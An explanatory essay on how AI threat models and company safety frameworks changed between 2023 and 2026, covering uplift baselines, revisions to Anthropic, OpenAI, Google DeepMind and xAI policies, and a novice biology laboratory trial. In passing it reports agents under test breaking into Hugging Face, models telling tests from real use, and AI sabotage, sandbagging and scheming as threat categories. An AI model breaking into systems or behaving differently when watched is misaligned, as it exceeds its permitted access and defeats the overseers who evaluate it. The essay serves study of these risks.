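# Revising AI threat models as capabilities, tools and defences change

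## What a threat model assumes and how it goes out of date

A threat model is an explicit account of how someone could cause serious harm. It covers the actor, the route, the defences in the way and, for artificial intelligence (AI), what the AI system adds. AI developers adapted the method from computer security and national security. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have used it to decide which abilities to test for and when a model needs stronger protection.

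Between 2023 and 2026, AI systems gained abilities and tools, more people got access to them, and the defences around them changed, so a threat model that was sensible when written could mislead a reader two years later. Developers expected some of this. In 2023, OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early set of rules for catastrophic risks, a "living document".

### Six parts, each with a date

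*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) defines threat modelling as anticipating how different actors might use advanced AI to do harm and mapping the paths they would take. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An analyst can start with a catastrophe and work back to what AI would have to contribute, or start with an AI capability and ask what someone could do with it. The Forum says good threat modelling usually does both.

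The threat actor is whoever causes the harm, from a lone novice to a state programme. The actor has resources (skill, money, equipment) and follows a route, which is the series of steps from intention to harm. Defences along that route include safeguards, which are measures such as filters, access limits and security controls that reduce misuse, theft or unintended action. The AI system's contribution is usually called uplift, which is how much more an actor can achieve with the system than with the other means available. The last element is severity, the size of the harm.

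Every part of a threat model depends on assumptions about the world at a particular date. Uplift is the clearest example, because it is the difference between what people can do with a model and what they can do without it, and both change over time. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" capability threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. (A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards.) In mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, while Microsoft compared a new model with whatever was already available.

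A fixed baseline keeps assessments comparable but ignores changes in the outside world. A moving baseline accounts for those changes but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", where each release adds a little risk and the total grows even though no single release adds enough to cross the threshold. If ten successive models each raised an attacker's odds by 10% over the previous one, the odds would end up about 2.6 times as high.

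The word *uplift* implies an improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because the evidence does not always support that implication.

### A novice and a chatbot, re-read in 2026

When Anthropic wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, large language models "were essentially chat interfaces", according to the company's announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). A natural threat model for such a system involves a novice asking a chatbot about a dangerous subject, for example in biology. The wording below is illustrative and not taken from any company.

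| Part | Assumption in 2023 | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An untrained person with bad intent types the questions | Failed as a full account |
| Resources | Lack of practical skill and equipment holds that person back | Still holds for lone actors |
| Route | The model returns text, and a person carries out every step | Failed |
| Defences | The developer's safeguards stand between model and user, and matter from release onwards | Failed |
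| Contribution | The model adds little to a search engine and a textbook | Unknown |
| Severity | A novice could reach known threats but not new ones | Unknown |

The route assumption failed most clearly. Models can now browse the web, write and run code, use computers and take a series of actions on their own, as Anthropic noted in the same announcement. Tool access is an AI system's ability to run code, browse, use accounts or operate other software and equipment. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, rather than only answering questions. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes delegating tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight.

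Novices with bad intent remain a threat, but once an AI system can act, it can also cause harm that the user does not intend. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) distinguishes between a malicious user, a user who does not realise where a legitimate request will lead, and an outsider who plants instructions in content that the agent reads. In the last case, both the user and the request are innocent. OpenAI adds a misaligned model that causes harm autonomously.

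The assumption about defences failed in two ways. First, a developer can neither monitor nor withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters. Second, a model can now cause harm before it is released. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of building and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. The paper was published weeks after agents under test had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

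The limit on a lone actor's resources still holds. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) interprets the evidence as showing that such people gain information and help with troubleshooting, but are still constrained by expertise and physical execution. This finding does not apply to organised groups, which can pool skills and equipment. It would also no longer hold if a model could run the laboratory equipment itself, which OpenAI's higher "Critical" threshold for biology already covers.

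The model's contribution is best recorded as unknown. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is weaker than a finding that the models do provide such help. On severity, OpenAI's 2025 thresholds still pair novices with known threats and experts with new ones, which is a modelling choice rather than a measurement.

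### Four sources of change

The table mixes changes that can happen separately.

Models themselves became more capable. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the programming tasks agents could reliably complete had grown within a year from ones that take a person under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour. Seven months later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra, "with the right tools and access", could discover new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

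An AI system's tools can change while its model stays the same, so *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) takes the whole system as its unit of analysis, including tools, interfaces and supporting software, rather than the model alone. The threat model in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) assumes that agents are well-meaning but fallible and that infrastructure works as designed. It still finds serious risk because people give agents more authority than the task requires, which suggests that granting an agent a new permission can matter as much as changing its model.

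A threat model can also go out of date when the actors or the availability of models change. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express availability as a multiplier on expected harm. The multiplier is 1 for access through a public API, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher for open weights, since users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers. These values are illustrative priors, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. New kinds of actor are harder to account for. Jackson and colleagues point out that the established cybersecurity frameworks assumed human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable, and don't cover AI systems as attackers.

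Defences move too, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. And they can move an estimate down.

### A defence that closes a route

Anterola and colleagues express the expected yearly harm along a route as the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. If every step has to work, the chance of success is the product of each step's chance of working, given that the earlier steps worked.

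Take an invented route with four steps and even odds at each. An attempt succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25% of the time. Then a supplier starts checking its customers, and the chance at the third step drops to 5%. Meanwhile a better AI model raises the chance at the first step to 90%. The new figure is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 1.1%. The model became more useful to the attacker and the chance of success still fell by more than four fifths. (The number of attempts might rise, which the formula counts separately.)

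All of this assumes that an actor can't avoid the check. Suppose another supplier checks nobody and offers a 30% chance of success at the same step. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one attempt works is 1 − (0.95 × 0.70) = 33.5%, and the probability of completing the whole route rises to about 7.5%, higher than it was originally. Anterola and colleagues also give every kind of actor the same chance at a given step, a simplification they acknowledge. Here it would hide large differences between actors, since an insider may easily pass a check that stops a stranger.

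### Wrong, stale or badly tested

A threat model that fails in 2026 has gone out of date only if its assumptions were true when its writers finished it.

A threat model can be incomplete from the start, before anything in the world changes. External reviewers found such a gap in a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the developer's threat model assumed severe harm requires an AI system with both situational awareness and stealth. The reviewers drew up their own routes to harm and concluded that ordinary unreliability could also cause severe harm.

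The chat-window assumption, by contrast, was a fair description in September 2023 but has since gone out of date. Some assumptions were partly wrong from the start and partly went out of date, such as the idea that safeguards matter only from release onwards. Model weights can be stolen before release, and Anthropic's first policy already called for safeguards against their theft. The narrower belief that a model still in testing could not itself do damage outside the company became outdated only later.

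A sound threat model can still have poor tests behind it, and revising the threat model does not fix them. OpenAI treats any one-off test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw those abilities out. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic has found that laboratory trials with human participants take so long that stronger models are available by the time the results come in.

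Outsiders can check whether a threat model is out of date only if its assumptions are published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 10% for publishing its risk models. The company had set its threshold at "material uplift" over other public sources but had not described, step by step, how the uplift would lead to harm, so outsiders could not check whether those steps still held.

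The critical essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* raises a harder objection, that OpenAI stopped treating "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody has identified, as a separate category of threat. It argues that OpenAI would now revise its framework only after a danger became known. The objection has force, but OpenAI's 2025 criteria for a tracked risk include an identifiable causal route and something to measure, and an unknown threat meets neither requirement. A separate category for such threats can justify caution, but testers can't use it to decide what to test.

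### Changing the model, the threshold or the safeguard

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes company frameworks as if-then commitments, in which specified safeguards follow if a model crosses a threshold. The threat model provides the reason for the threshold. A developer can change the threat model, the threshold or the safeguards without changing the other two.

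Astra met a threshold that OpenAI had written in April 2025 and had not changed since, so someone who compared only successive versions of the framework would have missed the most important development. In August 2026 OpenAI changed its safeguards first, pausing some training while it tightened controls, and promised to revise the framework later. A developer can also lower only the threshold for severity, which brings more scenarios into scope without making any of them more likely. The 2025 framework reserved "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, figures close to those in California and New York law.

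Developers can also drop a category without finding that the danger has gone. Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped a cyber category for which the company had never settled a threshold, although Anterola and colleagues note that its evaluations continue.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Framework texts show what a developer believed or promised on a given date. Readers can use them to tell when a threat model changed, but they are poor evidence that the change was right.

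Human trials give the most direct evidence of uplift because they compare people who have an AI system with people who have only, for example, the internet. Each result is specific to one group of participants, one set of tasks and one generation of models. Written tests, computer analyses and laboratory trials measure different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing their uplift estimates directly.

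Capability tests measure what an AI system can do without a human. The most demanding ones in cyber security use a cyber range, a simulated network where researchers can run attacks safely. Anterola and colleagues use a range with a 32-step attack on a corporate network. They call it the best public proxy for the relevant ability, but not a direct estimate of success in real crime.

Observed attacks show that an actor exists and that a route works. Companies and agencies compile them as threat intelligence, which covers only what somebody noticed and reported. It may miss a lot. American victims reported $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2024, while an estimate that Anterola and colleagues use puts the worldwide cost near $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The larger figure covers more countries and includes spending on defence, so the ratio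 doesn't measure under-reporting, but reported losses are clearly a minimum.

A single incident during a developer's own tests can refute the assumption that something cannot happen, even if it shows little about how often it will.

Government and international assessments weigh all these sources together, which makes them slower. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Forecasts are the only evidence here that directly concerns the future. They cannot establish that a threat exists, but a forecast with a date and a number records what its author expected, so anyone can later check how far off it was.

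## What successive versions of company safety frameworks changed

By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI replaced its 2023 Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind reached version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026.

These texts show what changed and when, but they are much weaker evidence of why, because companies choose which reasons to publish and keep their internal arguments private. The wording can also mislead readers about practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a company might strengthen its internal process while simplifying its public document, or do the opposite. Anthropic attaches a changelog with reasons, which makes its reversals easy to find, but that doesn't mean it changes its mind more often than a company that revises without comment.

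### Anthropic's nine versions

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers the whole period. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, adds detail on the first version.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Capability levels with required safeguards, and a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready |
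| 2.0 | October 2024 | First threshold for AI research; self-replication no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | AI research threshold split in two; new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Full rewrite, with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap; unilateral pause commitment dropped |
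| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded; freedom to pause stated explicitly |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, can request external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold reworded again; fewer staff see unredacted Risk Reports |

Under the 2023 version of Anthropic's framework, a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own would have triggered stronger safeguards. The 2024 revision turned that trigger into a checkpoint, which leads to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought the abilities it had first considered called for the stricter safeguards.

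Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates also includes an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, which lists four shortfalls. One round of evaluations finished three days late. Staff had replaced the placeholder tasks in the autonomy tests without updating the policy. Some evaluations didn't use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, nobody had explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy.

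Anthropic judged that all four lapses had posed minimal risk. In two cases, it responded by changing the rule. It lengthened the evaluation interval from three months to six because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also dropped the fixed margin because the science could not support a precise number. Both reasons are plausible, but the changes made the rules easier to meet, so any improvement in compliance after 2024 is partly due to them.

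### The AI research threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 because AI that speeds up AI development could produce advances faster than anyone can evaluate them. It has rewritten the threshold four times since.

The March 2025 version had two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", a measure that combines computing power with efficiency gains. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In effect, the company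 had begun doing much of what the lower level would have required without settling whether any model had reached it.

The current policy has no entry-level threshold for AI research, only a much higher one. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. It would also count a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Misaligned AI systems now have their own category, which depends on how heavily people rely on a system, what it can access and how well it can act covertly.

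Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified that "doubling" referred to the rate of progress itself. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' worth of gains, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily achieve that.

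The July 2026 revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI speeds up progress but the overall pace looks normal. Suppose a chip shortage would cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. Because 9 is 3 × 3, AI has doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic decided that such a case would not cross the threshold, since it is trying to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the creation of better AI systems. The reasoning is consistent, but it makes the threshold a poor early warning. If the shortage ended and the AI tools kept doubling the rate, the yearly gain would jump from ninefold to 81-fold. Anthropic can count an acceleration that it expects but has not yet observed, so the threshold could still give early warning if Anthropic foresaw the end of the shortage.

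A narrower threshold also postpones other duties. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it crosses this threshold. Its minimum requirement for external review applies to reports on highly capable models, and two of its three commitments related to competitors depend on the same term.

Google DeepMind made its threshold less specific. Its earlier framework gave a doubling of 2020–2024 rates as an example of substantial acceleration, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Since September 2025, the framework has referred only to "historical rates".

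### Risk Reports that set out threat models

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite moved much of the detail from the policy into Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report must set out the relevant threat models, the evidence about each AI model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify it. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

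Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the threat modelling itself is sufficient. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. This format gives outsiders more to check than a verdict on whether a threshold has been crossed. If new evidence undermines one claim, readers can see which part of the case needs revision.

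Anthropic's own staff still write the reports, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve them. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could read the fully unredacted text. Since then, the company has had to share it with at least 200 employees. It said it made the change because some material is sensitive and the company has grown.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's 2023 framework included a workstream for finding new kinds of risk and described its own list as "almost certainly not exhaustive". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) introduced five criteria for deciding which abilities to track. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

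Three areas met OpenAI's criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put five others into new "research categories": long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. It said these five could cause severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria, and that it was still developing threat models and tests for them.

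Listing some serious dangers as research categories was candid, but it left them without a threshold that would trigger safeguards. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy this way more than a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. After the break-in, OpenAI promised to rewrite the framework.

The 2025 update also changed the rules for release. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk", and would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate precautions. The two rules are hard to compare directly because the old limit, as they describe it, concerned the risk a model presented, whereas the 2025 "High" level concerns what a model can do. A highly capable model with good safeguards might present little risk, so the change isn't simply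 a loosening. The decision now depends more on whether OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group, considers the safeguards sufficient.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had a more specific complaint, to which this defence does not apply: the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models given additional training for a particular purpose. He said he was still happy overall to see an update.

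### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

OpenAI's 2025 update also removed persuasion from its framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the danger as a model that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

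| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Removed persuasion | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation |
| Main controls | Rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse | A safety review before external launch if a model reaches the threshold |
| Timing | Monitoring after release | Assessment before release |
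| Stated basis | Five general criteria, with no account of which one persuasion fails | Research into how generative AI manipulates people |

The anonymous safety researcher whom Goldman and Kahn quote defended OpenAI's decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than a biological weapon or a cyberattack. By that argument, persuasion would fail the measurability criterion. It might also fail the last criterion, since persuasion often works slowly and people can change their minds again. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the downgrade was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive.

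Persuasion can be measured up to a point. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept persuasion as a risk area and tested ten newly released models. They found that recent reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier generations, and they reduced measured shifts in opinion by up to 62% with their own training method. But these tests measured how well one model persuaded another, and didn't cover the several further steps it would take to change an election.

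The companies seem to disagree because they use different criteria for including a risk. Neither announcement cites a discovery about persuasion that would explain why one company removed it and the other added a similar risk.

### Agents, internal use and earlier warnings

Liu and colleagues gave four reasons for their February 2026 update. Models had become better at reasoning and coding, and they cited a 2025 estimate that the length of tasks agents could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. Chat interfaces were giving way to agents that plan and use tools. Researchers had identified new kinds of risk, including models that become broadly dishonest after training on small amounts of bad data. Open models accounted for about a third of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, by late 2025.

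All four are changes in the technology, its use or what researchers know about it. That makes this update easier to interpret than most company revisions, partly because a technical report contains few promises that anyone might want to drop. The update revises five of the original seven risk areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion between agents.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision also responded to a change in how people use models. The previous framework took an exploratory approach to misalignment and set warning levels for when a model starts to think deceptively. The new version added procedures for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Flynn and colleagues reasoned that such models might take actions nobody had directed, and that developers would probably integrate them into their own work. The company already reviewed safety cases before the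 external launch of any model that had reached a relevant threshold. For models with advanced AI research abilities, it extended these reviews to large internal deployments.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its safety framework in certain domains, to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. The framework's existing "critical" levels mark the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Anthropic has suggested that earlier or more measurable thresholds might also make sense for AI research, but version 3.4 of its framework does not include any.

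### Weaker wording without an explanation

A company can weaken its safety framework and present the change as learning. The most systematic attempt to check for this is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at SaferAI first published in December 2025 and later revised. It scores twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored risk governance, another scored everything else, and two more reviewed the results. Firm commitments earned more credit than phrases such as "may consider".

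Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

These scores measure what companies put in writing. A company could score well with a badly chosen threshold, or break its promises without losing a point. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the technology company that came third. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which is no longer in force.

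Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without a clear justification. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement. It had also removed specific capability thresholds that appeared in its draft. According to the study, Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

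The other company, Google DeepMind, made its changes in the revision that added harmful manipulation. Its previous framework stated that safety cases "will be updated" through adversarial testing and changes to threat models. In the new one, they "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also replaced the names of three oversight councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function", and it allowed comparisons with competitors' risks to count in release decisions. Flynn and colleagues introduced this version as the company's most comprehensive approach yet. That description can be accurate even though the update committed the company to less, because it also covered more threats.

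The study covers only two companies, so it can't show how common such weakening is. It does show why a changelog matters. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a commitment because it had learned something or because it no longer wanted to keep it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic did explain its most controversial change. Until 2026 it had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 ended that commitment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

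The policy itself commits Anthropic to delay only in two situations. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. In other situations, Anthropic can choose whether to pause.

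Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. A single company may also be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic cited an assessment by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

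The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on, which would make future promises between companies and governments harder to trust. In a follow-up post, thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and that public goals work better.

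The old commitment was less absolute than this dispute suggests. Version 2.2 already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. But few people read that provision as cancelling the main promise, and the critics' point about reliance still holds. Anthropic's argument may justify dropping the commitment, but the company still broke its promise to anyone who joined or supported it because of that commitment.

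In version 3.1, Anthropic made explicit that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It also sets public goals and grades its own progress on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company marked the goal complete in October 2026. Such goals can evidently produce work on time, but they don't oblige a company to stop if the work fails.

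In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This is some evidence for Karnofsky's side, since the company paused after giving up its earlier commitment. But a pause on general release is narrower than a pause on development, and Anthropic may not have acted purely at its own discretion. Eleven days earlier, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) had relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. If that second-hand account is right, some of the remaining commitments may have contributed to the pause.

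### Telling a correction from a relaxation

To test a revision, a reader can first apply the old and new wording to the developer's current models and note any duty that disappears. The reader can then look at the reason for the change. A reason about the danger, such as a different actor, route or defence, suggests a corrected threat model, while a reason about the duty, such as its cost, its feasibility or what competitors do, suggests a relaxed obligation, even if the argument is sensible. If the developer gives no reason, readers can fairly treat the change as a relaxation until it does.

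| Change | Duty that disappears | Reason given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024: self-replication | Automatic move to stronger safeguards | Early forms of the ability are less dangerous than it had assumed | Correction |
| Anthropic, May 2025: insiders | Security against sophisticated insiders | The main threats do not depend on theft by employees | Correction, but untested |
| OpenAI, 2025: persuasion | Assessment before release | General criteria only | Unexplained |
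| xAI, 2025: outside testing | External tests of safeguards | None | Relaxation |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: safety cases | Firm duty to update them | None specific to this change | Relaxation |
| Anthropic, February 2026: pause | Pausing regardless of competitors | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Relaxation, openly argued |

The May 2025 change on insiders is the hardest to judge. Anthropic argued that its biological and chemical threat model involved large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (prompting that gets around a model's safeguards) than from theft. For AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI system itself. These reasons concern the danger, so the change passes the second step. Yet Anthropic activated the security standard for the first time in the same month, and the exclusion made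 the standard easier to meet. The argument also has a gap, because a single employee who stole the model and posted it online would give large numbers of people unguarded access. Anthropic's position depends on such a theft being much less likely than a jailbreak, and the changelog contains no estimate of either likelihood.

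## Biological threat models: from novices to experts and state programmes

Anthropic's argument about insiders depended on a biological threat model with many possible attackers, none very capable. Most of the industry started with the same threat model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) compared the thresholds of six member companies and found slight variations on a single threshold, which an AI model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

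Starting with novices made sense because untrained people vastly outnumber trained biologists, so even a tiny chance of success per person could add up to a serious risk. Knowledge also seemed to be the main thing novices lacked, and a chatbot can easily supply it.

The "novice" in these frameworks is somewhat better equipped than an ordinary member of the public. Under Anthropic's threshold at the time, the novice had a basic background in science or engineering, some funding and up to a year of time, but no specialised expertise at the start. The Frontier Model Forum also cautioned that information alone may not get such a person past practical obstacles such as finding a laboratory or acquiring dangerous materials.

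Early human studies did little to settle whether language models provide uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) begins its list of past studies with a 2023 classroom exercise in which chatbots supplied relevant information, but the exercise produced no controlled estimate of uplift. In 2024 RAND compared 15 teams playing attackers, some with the web alone and others with the web and a language model, and found no significant difference (p = 0.64). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) classes the RAND study and one OpenAI published the same year among those that tested planning or finding information in text, not laboratory work. The models involved are long out of date, and RAND's 15 teams were too few to rule out a real effect even from the models of the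 time.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of novices in a real laboratory, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could search the internet but couldn't use AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content.

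Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless type of virus and measuring RNA. Together they represent the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The preregistered primary endpoint was completion of the cell, DNA and virus tasks. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

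| Measure | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks completed | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture completed | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| A "typical" task, estimated after the trial | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

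The AI group did very slightly worse on the primary endpoint. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants.

The last row comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted afterwards because so few people had finished the harder tasks. Pooling the evidence from all five tasks gives an estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. An analysis chosen after the fact deserves less weight than a registered one, but other models the researchers tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

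The researchers also broke the later four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them, and it succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. AI seems to have helped people start and keep going more than it helped them finish.

The transcripts suggest why. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group and got them right about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. (How much of laboratory work depends on skills that nobody can write down is a long-running dispute.)

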